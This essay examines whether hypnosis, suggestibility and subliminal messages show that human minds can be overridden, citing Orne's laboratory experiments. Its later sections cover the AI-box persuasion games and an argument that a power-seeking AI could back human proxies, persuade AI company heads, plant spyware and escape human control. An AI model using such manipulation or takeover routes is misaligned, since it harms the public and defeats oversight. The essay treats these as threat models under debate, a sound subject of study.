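# Hypnosis, suggestibility and subliminal messages as tests of whether human minds can be hacked

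## What hypnosis is and what hacking a mind would mean

Hypnosis is a procedure in which one person, the hypnotist, asks another to relax and concentrate, then gives them suggestions. The opening instructions are called the induction. A suggestion is a statement that something will happen to the person ("your arm is rising"), rather than an order or an argument. For more than two centuries, doctors, priests, lawyers and novelists have worried that people who respond to suggestions might be unable to refuse anything. This makes hypnosis the oldest candidate for what people now call hacking a mind.

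The general question is whether any input made of words, sounds or images can reliably override a person's will. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in it, and some people expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to find inputs that make almost anyone do almost anything. Skeptics answer that hypnotists, advertisers and intelligence agencies looked for such inputs for over a century and found none. Deciding who is right requires knowing the experiments on hypnosis, suggestibility and subliminal messages (words, pictures or sounds too brief or faint to notice consciously). It also requires agreeing on what would count as success, because "control", "manipulation" and "hacking" cover several quite different things.

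### Ways of getting someone to act

Suppose there is a snake on the floor. One person in the room is determined not to touch it, and another wants them to pick it up. The second person has several options.

- Persuasion: "It's harmless, and handling it is the quickest way to lose your fear." The listener can weigh this and say no.
- Deception: the light is poor, and the persuader says that the snake is a rope.
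- Coercion: "Pick it up or lose your job."
- Incapacitation: the persuader slips the person a sedative and closes their limp fingers around the snake.
- Override: the person hears a phrase and picks up the snake, still knowing what it is and still determined not to touch it.

An override is an input that by itself makes a person do what they are firmly set against, without false information, threats, payment or drugs. Everyone agrees that those four kinds of influence exist, but people dispute whether overrides do.

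Someone who picks up the "rope" has been deceived, not overridden. Their will worked normally on a false belief, since few people object to picking up a rope. A flashlight or a second opinion protects against the lie, but neither would help against an override, because the person already has the facts. A deceiver also needs a believable story for each act, and for some acts and some listeners there may be none.

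Deception can still be deadly. In *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) imagined a hypnotist who hands someone a gun, tells them it is a cigarette lighter, shows them how to use it as one and asks them to light a cigarette with the barrel pointing at their head. The person could die without ever wanting to. Orne distinguished this case from the popular idea that a hypnotist can compel people to act against their wishes, and he knew of no definitive evidence for that idea. He reasonably counted the lighter as a true effect of hypnosis if the person saw a lighter only because of the suggestion, since an ordinary lie would hardly have worked. A suggestion that could make anyone see a lighter would be alarming, but it would be a power over perception rather than a power to compel unwanted acts, and it would need its own evidence.

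### What a claim of mind hacking must show

A claim that someone has found a way to hack minds has to pass four tests. The person must do something they are set against, the input itself must cause them to do it, the input must work on most people, and the persuader must be able to choose what they do. An input that passes only the first two tests overrides somebody, but the more alarming predictions require a reliable override, which passes all four.

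Outrageous behavior under hypnosis is poor evidence that someone acted against their will. Orne once watched a hypnotist, a counselor at a boys' camp, suggest to a kitchen worker that he walk in on the camp director's Sunday service the next day and announce loudly that the director's mustache looked atrocious and had to go. The man did so with aplomb. Orne remarked that it must have been very gratifying to say this to a pompous superior and have an excuse ready. People also half want to do some things, such as cheating in an exam or stealing from someone they detest, and a small push might be enough. Orne's remedy was to urge the person to do the act while awake, and to count compliance under hypnosis only if they had first refused. Even then, compliance is fairly weak evidence that hypnosis overrode their will, since people refuse many things that they are not firmly set against.

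It is harder to establish that hypnosis caused someone to comply, because people comply with so many requests without it. Orne used to open lectures by asking one student to take off his jacket, another to exchange neckties with his neighbor, and a third to remove his shoes. No student ever refused, and he pointed out that the audience would have marveled at their helplessness if they had been hypnotized. In a small experiment, he told casual acquaintances to do five push-ups. Those who had agreed to do him a favor typically asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" Doctors, scientists and stage entertainers already have a lot of authority before any induction begins. Orne therefore asked whether hypnosis can get a person to do something that the same hypnotist, in the same relationship, could not get them to do without it. A person who believes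 that hypnosis is irresistible may also comply because they feel free of responsibility. Orne compared this to soldiers, whose organization lets them carry out destruction without much guilt, and he attributed the effect to the social situation rather than to a hypnotic state.

The requirement that an input work on most people matters because responsiveness to hypnosis varies widely. Terhune, Cleeremans and colleagues report in *Hypnosis and top-down regulation of consciousness* that about 10 to 15% of people respond to most standard suggestions, including the difficult ones. A technique that controlled only this group would be a serious danger to them, but it would not make human minds in general hackable.

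A persuader with a purpose needs to choose which act an input produces, and a reflex doesn't allow that. A sudden loud bang makes nearly everyone flinch, even people who have resolved not to, but nobody can use a bang to make someone sign a contract. Reflexes like this show only that the will does not govern some of the body's responses.

### An ordinary session

A laboratory hypnosis session is rather dull compared with a stage show. It starts with the person's consent, which Terhune and Lynn, two psychologists who study hypnosis, write is required. They add that nobody can hypnotize a person against their will.

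The induction comes next. According to *Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine*, it lasts around 20 minutes on the Stanford and Harvard scales, the standard measures of how many suggestions a person responds to. The hypnotist asks the person to fix their eyes on a point, relax and listen, and says that they will grow drowsy and soon be deeply asleep. The talk of sleep remains for historical reasons, and hypnosis has nothing to do with natural sleep. Other inductions ask people to imagine something or startle them with a sudden movement or word (Terhune and Cardeña, 2016). The choice of induction makes little difference. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, induction increases suggestibility only modestly.

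The hypnotist then gives the suggestions, usually starting with the easy ones. Motor suggestions call for a movement. *Attention or instruction* reproduces one from the Harvard scale, in which the hypnotist asks the person to imagine a force pulling their hands toward each other and says that the hands will move together, slowly at first, then closer and closer. Challenge suggestions call for the person to be unable to make a movement. For example, the hypnotist says that the person's arm is stiff and then invites them to bend it. Fewer people respond to these. Suggestions about perception and memory are harder still. The hypnotist may say that a mosquito is buzzing nearby, that a voice is asking questions over a loudspeaker, or that the person will open their eyes and fail to see an object in front of them. In age regression, the person imagines being a child again.

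Toward the end, the hypnotist may suggest amnesia, telling the person that they will remember nothing of the session until a prearranged signal. A posthypnotic suggestion is one to be carried out after hypnosis ends, often at a cue, such as touching an ankle when the hypnotist taps on the table. The hypnotist then ends the hypnosis, gives the cue, watches what happens and lifts the amnesia. One common version of the test, with twelve suggestions and a point for each success, takes about 45 minutes, according to *Hypnotic susceptibility and affective states in bipolar I and II disorders*.

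People who respond well to hypnosis mainly report that their responses seem to happen by themselves, such as an arm rising without their feeling that they are raising it, and that what the hypnotist suggests seems real. Kihlstrom (2016), in *Hypnosis*, describes the classic case as conviction "bordering on delusion" together with involuntariness "bordering on compulsion". The wording of suggestions encourages the feeling of involuntariness. "Raise your hand" implies that the listener will do the raising, whereas "your hand will rise" describes an event. But feeling that they have no choice does not mean that people have none. Orne pointed out that a person may feel wholly under the hypnotist's control and still be able to end the session as soon as the hypnotist asks for something they find unacceptable.

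The hypnotist also does less than the popular picture suggests. Kihlstrom compares the role to that of a coach or tutor, thinks it takes very little skill, and even says that in an important sense all hypnosis is self-hypnosis. If he is right, most of what happens depends on the listener, and the swinging watch and commanding gaze are irrelevant.

Specialists still disagree about whether the procedure also produces a special mental state. The hypnosis division of the American Psychological Association adopted a definition of hypnosis as a "state of consciousness" with focused attention, reduced awareness of the surroundings and a greater capacity to respond to suggestion. Lynn, Green and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding Hypnosis in Science*, objected that the evidence for such a state is slim, and that nearly all the typical responses also occur when motivated people receive suggestions without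 any induction. They added that if hypnosis is any condition of narrowed attention and raised suggestibility, a harsh police interrogation or torture might count as hypnosis. Defining hypnosis by its procedure excludes coercion and leaves open whether the procedure produces a special state.

### From animal magnetism to "hackable animals"

Modern hypnosis descends from the practice of Franz Anton Mesmer (1734–1815), who believed that an imbalance of a physical force he called animal magnetism caused disease, and that he could cure patients by redistributing it. The treatment typically ended in convulsions, which Mesmer called crises. In 1784 a French royal commission under Benjamin Franklin ran what may have been the first controlled psychological experiments. It concluded that the effects were often genuine but came from the patients' imagination rather than a physical force. Orne quotes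 a French commission of the same year as finding that the treatment "must necessarily be dangerous to morality". The subject has therefore involved two ideas since the start, that the power lies in the listener's own mind and that somebody else might exploit it.

The image of the obedient sleeper came a little later, when one of Mesmer's followers magnetized a young shepherd. The shepherd had no convulsions but fell into a sleepwalking state, followed instructions, and afterwards remembered nothing. By the middle of the nineteenth century, opinion had split over whether people in such states could resist. James Braid, the British physician whose term "neurohypnotism" gave hypnosis its name, concluded in 1843 that hypnotized people could still refuse and that suggested crime was impossible. In 1856 the Roman Inquisition warned all bishops that some of the magnetized were completely under the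 magnetizer's control.

The quarrel became a scientific one in France in the 1880s, between physicians at Nancy and at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. At Nancy, Hippolyte Bernheim regarded the hypnotized person as an automaton who complied with any suggestion, and his colleague Jules Liégeois supported this view with many cases from the French courts between 1830 and 1888. At the Salpêtrière, Jean-Martin Charcot, Pierre Janet and Georges Gilles de la Tourette observed that even deeply hypnotized people refused suggestions they found disagreeable. Although Charcot regarded hypnosis as akin to hysteria, a disorder of the nervous system, his school thought it less dangerous than the Nancy physicians did, who explained it by suggestibility and believed that it could produce criminals. Joseph Delboeuf disagreed with the rest of the Nancy school about this danger, and Bernheim later moved to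 a middle position.

The argument lasted so long partly because each side could explain away any case that seemed to contradict it. Gilles de la Tourette held that people under hypnosis do nothing against their basic moral sentiments, and that anyone who did commit such an act had only revealed their true sentiments. The American psychologist Wesley Wells, a twentieth-century defender of the opposite view, held that a hypnotized person must carry out every suggestion, and that if someone refused, the hypnosis had not been deep enough. Orne objected that both sides decided what a case meant after seeing how it came out. The solution is to decide beforehand what the person opposes and what counts as adequate hypnosis.

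Orne noted in 1962 that writers had for fifty years portrayed the hypnotized person as a helpless tool who commits repugnant acts for the hypnotist's benefit. The best-known example is *The Manchurian Candidate*, Richard Condon's 1959 novel, filmed in 1962, in which communist captors turn an American prisoner of the Korean War into an assassin who kills on cue and remembers nothing. The story has nearly everything that an override requires, including murders that the man would never choose to commit. American intelligence agencies took the possibility seriously enough to investigate it. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the psychologist Steven Jay Lynn still counts "blind obedience" among the common myths about hypnosis.

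Talk of "hacking humans" is more recent and comes more from computing than from hypnosis. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018, where, according to The Sociable's *How to hack a human 101* (2018), he traced it to advances in machine learning and biology. At Davos two years later, he put it as an equation, B × C × D = AHH!, meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans (Harari, 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*). He said people should get used to being "hackable animals".

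Harari uses "hacking" to mean more than override. He says a system that understands people better than they understand themselves can predict their feelings and decisions, manipulate them, and eventually make decisions for them. In one of his examples, a wristband detects anger during the leader's speech and the wearer ends up in a labor camp, which is coercion aided by surveillance. In others, people voluntarily let Netflix choose their films or Google settle what is true. None of this requires an input that makes people do what they firmly oppose. But hypnosis research can help check Harari's explanation of past failures. He argues that the Gestapo and the KGB could not hack millions of people because nobody then had enough computing power, data or knowledge of biology. On that view, the obstacle was the persuaders' ignorance, and a better-informed persuader might overcome it.

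## What each side concludes from hypnosis

If the Gestapo failed to hack people only because it knew too little, a machine that knows far more might succeed. People usually call this possibility superpersuasion, meaning persuasion well beyond what the best human persuaders achieve. Some use the word only for talk that wins the listener over, while others also count blackmail, bribery, deception, drugs and hypnosis, and some of the disagreement disappears once they notice this difference. The remaining disagreement is between three positions. Skeptics think hypnosis shows that words cannot override anyone. Their opponents think it shows only what human hypnotists can do. A third group thinks an AI would not need to override people.

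### The skeptics' case

Skeptics point out that an ordinary hypnosis session requires consent. In their view, hypnosis works mostly on people who want the hypnotist to persuade them, and someone who doesn't want this is very hard to persuade. They see the same pattern in sales. Salespeople need some skill, but past a fairly low bar, the successful ones are mainly those who find the right customers and make many attempts. Selling a car to someone who doesn't want one is close to impossible. If hypnosis is similar, even a much better hypnotist would get nowhere with an unwilling person.

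Skeptics are also unimpressed by history's great persuaders. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian imperial couple because they believed he could heal their hemophiliac son, and people with stronger wills saw what was happening and murdered him. Famous politicians typically rise once or twice, in a single political setting, so their talent is hard to separate from their timing. Some skeptics infer that persuasion has a lower skill ceiling than chess or mathematics.

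The economist Bryan Caplan took the skeptical view in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He was confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said, and Wiblin agreed.

Caplan is very likely right, but his claim is narrow. It concerns a ten-word message, one of the most extreme acts possible and a man with no wish to commit it. It does not cover what a year of conversation could do, or what ten words could do to somebody unusually suggestible. Nobody could test every such message, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10<sup>43</sup> sequences of ten. A machine would have to use an imperfect model of Caplan to predict which ones might work.

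Caplan himself thinks that words can do a lot, given time. Earlier in the same interview, he said that a psychologically normal person who listens to a very biased news source for long enough will find it very hard not to absorb its views, even if they know about the bias. He also estimated, from polls of his Twitter followers, that he had talked people into having hundreds of children, mainly through his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids*. Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant, called his own decision to have a child a close call and put the chance that the book had tipped it at 10 or 20%. All of these are examples of ordinary persuasion rather than override, and ordinary persuasion should work best on close decisions like Wiblin's.

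In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, Caplan defends his doubts more generally by arguing that observation teaches more about the world than imagination does. On whether a mind could keep making itself smarter, he points out that people with high IQs don't typically get smarter as adults. By the same rule, the record of real hypnotists is better evidence about persuasion than stories about irresistible machines. But observations of a changing technology go out of date. Caplan told Wiblin that he had dismissed AI as "vaporware" and that GPT-3 got a D on his labor economics exam. Three months later GPT-4 got an A, which astonished him.

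Other skeptical arguments concern the channel rather than the listener. Skeptics say that a chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces, and they think a machine limited to sending text has a similar handicap. It can't offer anyone a salary, a romance or a ride in a fast car, and human persuaders rely heavily on giving people what they want. The listener also knows they are dealing with a machine and can close the laptop. As the story goes, early cinema audiences ducked when a train came toward them on the screen. Films are far more realistic now, but audiences stay in their seats because they know they are in a cinema.

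The size of this handicap is debatable. Many people already ask AI systems for advice about their work and private lives, and a system that gives good advice every day has something to offer in exchange. It could earn a lot of trust by running a company well, without any special talent for persuasion.

To say where they think the possible ends, some skeptics sort persuaders into levels:

- Subhuman: the system persuades people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson would.
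- Ordinary human: it does as well as a friend who really wants something, or the best salesperson at the local car dealership.
- Charismatic leader: it can get people to devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen.
- Hypnotic: it has much stronger effects than any human persuader, though still limited ones. It might give millions of people a charismatic leader fitted to each of them, with all the leaders steering toward the same goal. Or it might get individuals to do some things they would never normally do, by means that nobody understands.
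- Arbitrary behavioral control: one noise makes the listener's arm move an inch to the left, and another makes them pick up an axe and start swinging it.

The ability to make people do anything one chooses would be the clearest case of a reliable override. A skeptic can accept that an AI might act as a personal charismatic leader to millions of people and, without contradiction, reject any stronger claim. Some doubt that even tailoring messages to each person would add much, because advertisers and religious movements already tailor theirs to different groups, and a hundred or so profiles might capture most of the differences between people.

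This high level is called "hypnotic" after the popular picture of hypnosis, but real hypnotists spend much of their time getting volunteers to raise their arms. Skeptics cite real hypnosis as evidence that the level is out of reach. They say that hypnosis cannot make people harm themselves or others, that it needs a suggestible person in a receptive setting, and that it may be nothing more than people going along with the hypnotist. The last claim weakens their case, because if hypnotized people are merely going along, hypnosis is a poor test of override, and its failure to produce one is weak evidence that nothing else could.

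### Blaming the hypnotists

People who expect more from AI can accept nearly all of this record and attribute it to the limits of hypnotists. Few people practice hypnosis, they usually work with one client at a time, and they have no good theory of which words to use. An AI could study far more sessions than any hypnotist will see and perhaps work out principles that humans have missed.

Manipulating people might not even require psychological principles. Social media companies can use algorithms called multi-armed bandits, which try several options on users and shift toward whichever gets the best results. With millions of users, such an algorithm can find what works without anyone knowing why. Some people worry that it would discover tricks psychologists have overlooked. One possible trick is to show people fools promoting an idea, so that the fear of losing status stops them from considering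 it.

However, trial and error requires a result that the system can measure. A platform can count clicks within seconds, but it can rarely detect whether a message changed someone's deepest commitments. If the goal is an act that almost everyone refuses, the system will also have very few successes to learn from. Kihlstrom's view that hypnosis takes very little skill is another problem for this position, because if a beginner can do most of what a master does, extra skill may add little.

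A more abstract argument is that if a person is physically able to do something, some state of their brain would make them do it. A controller would only have to work out what that state is and bring it about. Fiction writers have imagined this for decades. In Charles Stross's story "Antibodies" (2000), a newborn AI plays psychedelic videos to police officers to break into their brains, as a hacker breaks into a program. Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006) calls such technology YGBM, for "You-Gotta-Believe-Me".

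The premise is hard to deny, since people do sometimes pick up axes, but the conclusion requires much more. Some sequence of sights and sounds must lead from the person's present brain state to the desired one, somebody must find that sequence, and it must work before the person looks away. Experiments on rats show how large the gap between premise and conclusion is. Researchers have triggered and suppressed seizures by activating particular neurons, but they first had to add proteins that made the neurons sensitive to light, and then shine light onto the exposed brain. Causing a seizure is also probably much easier than making someone walk across a room and pick something up, because a seizure is a breakdown of normal brain activity.

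Skeptics suggest several reasons why the gap might never close. The brain, like the weather, may be too chaotic to steer precisely for long. Simulating it may take more computation than any machine could perform. Or a conversation may carry too little information, both about the person and back to them. For example, two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack on one would generally fail on the other, and someone who saw only the screens would not know which attack to use.

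Believers have a good reply from computer security, where attackers keep finding routes that nobody thought to guard. In one case that most people would have called impossible, researchers recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers that shared a USB hub with it. The phone drew slightly different amounts of power as it calculated, which made the light flicker. Because a video camera records each frame line by line, the researchers could measure the flicker far more often than 60 times a second.

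On this view, a machine would treat the brain as a system made of parts and look for any way to get a useful result from it. A person who says "I can always refuse" has misunderstood this threat, because they imagine a machine that argues with them and fails because they are stubborn. The machine could even exploit that stubbornness by leading the person to conclude that they are immune and can safely keep talking to it.

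The phone example is a good reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, but it is weaker evidence that an attack on the mind exists. People believe in the power-light attack because researchers demonstrated it. Researchers can also repeat an attack on identical devices as often as they like, while no two brains are alike and nobody can reset one after a failed attempt. The machine would have persuaded or deceived the stubborn listener who goes on talking, which is worrying but different from overriding their mind.

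Another version of this position needs no strange inputs. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders seem to win agreement almost by magic. Each one fails with most people, but most people may be susceptible to at least one of them. If so, a system that combined their abilities and chose the right approach for each listener would be more persuasive than any of them.

This argument requires different people to be vulnerable to different kinds of persuasion. Suppose there are twenty persuaders, and each succeeds with a tenth of the population. If their successes are independent, about 88% of people will give in to at least one persuader (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). But if all twenty succeed with the same tenth, the combined system will reach only 10% of people.

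It also requires that a machine be able to copy what the persuaders do. Words that work when a large, frightening man says them may fail when a child or a computer says them. Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as talk. Daryl Davis, a Black musician who persuaded members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave, relied on more than good arguments. Converts generally come to want what the persuader wants, so a machine that could do all this might be a superpersuader without ever overriding anyone's will.

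### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about superintelligent AI, tested the claim that people can always refuse more directly. He sought out people who were sure that even a superintelligence could not talk them into releasing it from a sealed computer. In games that began in 2002, he played the AI and they played its gatekeeper. They exchanged text messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win simply by refusing until time ran out. The rules forbade Yudkowsky to offer any real-world inducement. By his own account, he won three games out of five, but he has never published the transcripts.

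Many people take the results as proof that a machine could talk its way out of confinement, since even a human managed it through text alone. Skeptics reply that the gatekeepers knew they were exchanging messages with Yudkowsky and not guarding a dangerous machine. Real prisons hold people of normal human intelligence, often with imperfect security, and very few prisoners persuade a guard to let them go.

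The objection is serious, because releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody, and Orne's push-ups showed that people readily do things in an experiment that they would question outside it. A gatekeeper might, for example, decide that losing would usefully warn others about AI. But knowing that the opponent was human could have made refusing easier, since a real superintelligence might be more impressive. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell which effect was larger, or whether Yudkowsky won by persuasion or by a trick.

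The games are therefore weak evidence of override. Yudkowsky chose the act in advance and the gatekeepers opposed it, but it is unclear how firmly they did so or what changed their minds, and five unusual volunteers can't represent most people. The games are better evidence that people overestimate their own resistance, since some gatekeepers who were sure they would refuse did not. That should make other people's confident predictions, including Caplan's, slightly less convincing, although losing a game is far less drastic than suicide.

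### Whether slight superiority is enough

Some people accept almost everything the skeptics say about override and still worry. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could pick human proxies and help them take over a country. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all took power without irresistible persuasion, which shows that it is possible. Twentieth-century dictators could also order people to build whatever they needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI with such a proxy could have people build the infrastructure it needs to operate without them. The post presents this as a lower bound and predicts that a superintelligence would find faster routes.

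The post began as a reply to a friend, who held that power is mostly an efficient market, in which so many people want power that no easy way of getting it stays open for long. People also adapt and push back when they notice strange things happening in their society, whereas a computer can be hacked from one minute to the next. A related objection is that dictators were lucky to live at moments when someone like them could rise.

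The post replies that an AI can wait for luck. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity. An AI could back many proxies at once, abandon those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. It also notes that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Such open ambition is rare in the general population but much more common among dictators, which suggests that their success was not pure luck.

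This shows that ambition helps, but not that it is enough. The post concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many proxies works only if the failures don't put everyone else on guard. The dictators also had parties, armies and secret police, so their careers show what persuasion can achieve when combined with force.

A quicker route would be to persuade the head of an AI company. According to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, these leaders would be easier to persuade than most people, since they tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased toward things they helped create. Their companies' models write software that runs almost everywhere, so an AI that controlled such a company could plant spyware on a huge scale. It could also reach about a billion people through chat. The post adds that some adults are clearly open to influence by AI already, citing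 people who have developed delusions while using chatbots.

A persuader who can choose among targets doesn't need a high success rate. Suppose an approach works on one person in ten, and any one of five executives could grant an AI's request. If their responses are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is about 41%. With an approach that works on one person in a hundred, it drops to about 5%. Hypnosis research is relevant because a technique that affects only a susceptible minority might be enough for someone who can choose their targets, which skeptics tend to overlook.

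Another version of the argument, from a commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, is that superpersuasion is about scale and cost. Bribery doesn't scale because money runs out, whereas conversation with a machine is cheap. In the commenter's view, an AI slightly better than the best human persuader for each target could talk to a large part of a community at once, and members would then start persuading one another and enforcing the new views.

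Immediately after Caplan's remark about the ten words, Wiblin cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky argues that machines no more capable than smart humans could still overwhelm humanity by sheer numbers, because software can copy itself while the human population grows by about 1% a year. Caplan answered that he would not worry as long as humans program the machines to serve human ends. The argument had shifted from persuasion to whether people will control AI systems' goals.

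This third position also faces decent objections. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that evolution shaped humans to persuade each other but not to do mathematics, so machines may take longer to surpass them at persuasion than at mathematics. Another pointed out that power over others is close to zero-sum. If everybody has a persuasive AI, more people will compete for influence and no one may have much of it. This would protect people only if the best systems were widely available.

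### The facts in dispute

The three positions make different predictions, and evidence exists on most of them:

- Will hypnotized people do harmful things that they would refuse to do for the same person while awake? Skeptics predict that they won't. Those who blame the hypnotists could explain a negative result, but a positive one would help them a great deal.
- Do more time, more trust and a worse motive change the outcome? An experimenter may have an hour with a volunteer, whereas an abusive therapist can have years with a patient.
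- When a hypnotized person's arm seems to rise by itself, have they lost control of it or only the feeling of control? If they have lost only the feeling, hypnosis contains no weak override for a better hypnotist to strengthen.
- Are the same people susceptible to every kind of influence, and does their susceptibility stay the same over time? The combined-persuaders argument needs different people to have different weaknesses. The argument from slight superiority can make do with a fixed minority.
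- Can a message that people never notice steer what they do? Skeptics rely on the listener's ability to refuse, and nobody can deliberately refuse a message they are unaware of.
- Can sights and sounds change perception, memory or the brain without consent, and precisely enough for the persuader to choose the resulting act? The argument from brain states requires both.
- How do existing AI systems compare with the best human persuaders, and how much do they gain by tailoring messages to individuals? Even a small advantage matters to those who think that override is unnecessary, while even a large one would not amount to override.

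## Laboratory tests of harmful acts under hypnosis

In 1889 the psychologist Pierre Janet described a deeply hypnotized woman at the Salpêtrière who, in front of an audience of lawyers and doctors, stabbed people with rubber daggers, poisoned their tea with sugar and carried out every other crime the hypnotist asked for. After the guests had left, some students who stayed behind to wake her decided to end on a lighter note. They told her that she was alone, was about to take a bath and should undress. She woke immediately, greatly disturbed. Orne and Holland (1968) retell the story in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions* because a rubber dagger can't hurt anybody, whereas undressing in front of the students would have humiliated her.

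Hypnotists at the time often staged fake murders. Gilles de la Tourette's best-known experiment, according to *The forgotten Gilles de la Tourette*, had Blanche Wittman, a famous patient of Charcot's, "poison" one of his colleagues. Bernheim, Liégeois and others gave their subjects harmless weapons, which some or all of them used. The British physician J. Milne Bramwell objected that these people had done something simple and harmless, which counted as a crime only because the hypnotist called it one. He also described a girl who refused, under hypnosis, to uncover her chest for a physician who had often examined her while she was awake. Orne knew of a patient who had often been in trouble for fist fighting as a child. She would not make a fist under hypnosis but did so without hesitation once awake.

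A single refusal is enough to refute the claim that hypnotized people must obey every suggestion, so these anecdotes are good evidence against it. They do little to show that everyone would refuse a harmful act, or that a better hypnotist would also have failed with the same women.

### Wallets, acid and rattlesnakes

Later experimenters tried more realistic crimes. In the 1930s and 1940s, Milton Erickson, Wesley Wells and others asked hypnotized people to steal a dollar bill, pick up someone else's wallet or tear up supposedly important notes. Wells got people to do such things simply by telling them to, but Erickson, an American psychiatrist who thought hypnosis could not compel anyone, did not get them to comply. Orne concluded that the results depended more on the investigator than on the task. He also doubted that the participants saw these acts as crimes. If a respectable researcher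 tells a volunteer to take somebody's dollar, the volunteer can assume the researcher will pay it back.

In a US Army experiment, John Watkins told a hypnotized soldier that an officer in the room was Japanese and that he should attack. The soldier did so, and several people had to hold him back. Orne pointed out that the soldier had a good excuse for hitting an officer, which he may have enjoyed, and that having people ready to restrain him made it easier to act convincingly. Even if the soldier really saw the officer as an enemy, the suggestion deceived him rather than overriding his will.

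In 1939 L. W. Rowland tested whether hypnotized people would carry out plainly dangerous acts. He told two deeply hypnotized people that a large, active rattlesnake was a coil of rope, and asked them to reach into a box and pick it up. One reached for it at once, but a pane of invisible glass blocked the way. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to continue. Two more people tried to grab the snake even though Rowland had not disguised what it was. Another two threw sulfuric acid at an assistant's face after being told that the acid was very dangerous. Rowland then asked 42 people who were not hypnotized to pick up the snake. All but one were badly frightened and would not come near the box.

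P. C. Young repeated these tests with eight deeply hypnotized people and reported in 1952 that seven of them would handle snakes and throw nitric acid. The same people recoiled from these acts when awake. Writers on hypnosis often cited the two studies as proof that it could produce dangerous and antisocial behavior.

Rowland and Young both pressed their hypnotized subjects hard to comply, but Rowland did not press his 42 visitors in the same way, and Young did not press his subjects once they were awake. Asking people whether they would pick up a rattlesnake puts much less pressure on them than telling them to do it and plainly expecting them to obey. Either the hypnosis or the pressure could therefore explain the results.

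### The Sydney experiment

In 1960, Orne and Frederick Evans tested at the University of Sydney whether hypnosis gives an experimenter any control over people beyond what taking part in an experiment already gives. They followed Young's procedure as closely as they could, with the help of an unpublished manuscript in which he described his apparatus, and reported the study in *Social control in the psychological experiment* (1965).

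Evans screened student volunteers for at least two hours each and chose six who responded to hypnosis extremely well and six who had shown no response in at least two long attempts. He asked the unresponsive six to act as simulators, which meant faking hypnosis before a hypnotist who did not know who was faking. He told them that fooling an expert was very difficult but possible. He let each of them watch one good hypnotic subject but gave them no other training, and he did not mention that the study involved harmful acts.

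Orne, the hypnotist, did not know which of the twelve participants were faking, so he could not press the hypnotized ones harder, even unconsciously. This is the main advantage of using simulators. Ordinary control participants know that they are controls, and so does the experimenter, who may treat them differently without realizing it.

After the induction, Orne led each person with their eyes closed to a large wooden box with a window in the front, and told them that they would have an irresistible urge to do whatever he said. They began by taking out a coin and a piece of chalk, then a gecko, then a harmless green tree snake. The next three tasks looked dangerous:

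- An assistant in thick X-ray gloves put a red-bellied black snake into the box, one of the most venomous snakes in Australia. Orne told the person to pick it up by the middle. By then a sheet of plate glass had slid silently across the window, and anyone who reached for the snake banged their hand on it. The glass was so hard to see that several members of the psychology department bruised their knuckles out of curiosity.
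- Orne poured fuming nitric acid into a dish and let the person watch it eat away at a halfpenny for about a minute. He then told them to take the coin out with their bare hand as fast as possible and plunge the hand into a basin of soapy water. The acid was real.
- While Orne washed the person's hand and blocked their view, the acid was swapped for a harmless liquid of the same color. He then told them that they were furious with Evans, who was now visible at the other end of the box, and that they must throw the acid in his face.

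Orne and Evans also tested several groups who were neither hypnotized nor faking it. The table gives all the results.

| Group | What the experimenter conveyed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Six hypnotized people | Firm expectation of compliance | Five did everything |
| The same five, awake the next day | A question about willingness, with no firm expectation | Two tried to pick up the snake and threw the acid; another took out the coin |
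| Six simulators | Firm expectation of compliance | All six attempted everything |
| Six waking people | Firm expectation of compliance | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of these refused the snake |
| Six waking people, treated like Rowland's visitors | Expectation of refusal, with some pressure | Three tried to pick up the snake; one attempted the acid tasks |
| Waking people who skipped the easy tasks | Mixed | Two tried to pick up the snake and threw the acid; a third went for the coin |
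| Faculty colleagues | Informal request | Nobody would even take out the coin |

The sixth hypnotized person became so upset at the sight of the harmless lizard that Orne could not give her the other tasks, so she did not exactly refuse.

Orne and Evans reproduced Young's result, including the contrast between hypnosis and waking, and then showed that it did not require hypnosis. The simulators did everything at least as readily as the hypnotized people. They seemed more hesitant with the snake but more violent with the acid. Some threw the dish as well as the liquid, while the hypnotized people sometimes failed to splash Evans at all.

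Simulators have an unusual motive, since they are trying to please one experimenter by fooling another. Most of the waking people whom Orne firmly expected to comply also put their fingers in the acid, though they had nobody to fool, which suggests that this motive was not the whole explanation. The last waking group was meant to test whether the easy tasks had led people step by step to the dangerous ones. Its results are hard to interpret because the two experimenters had different ideas of how hard to press people and did not notice until the study was over.

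Elizabeth Erickson also objected that hypnosis might sharpen people's eyesight enough for them to see the glass. The objection does not matter, because the hypnotized people were not much bolder than the simulators.

### Why the participants felt safe

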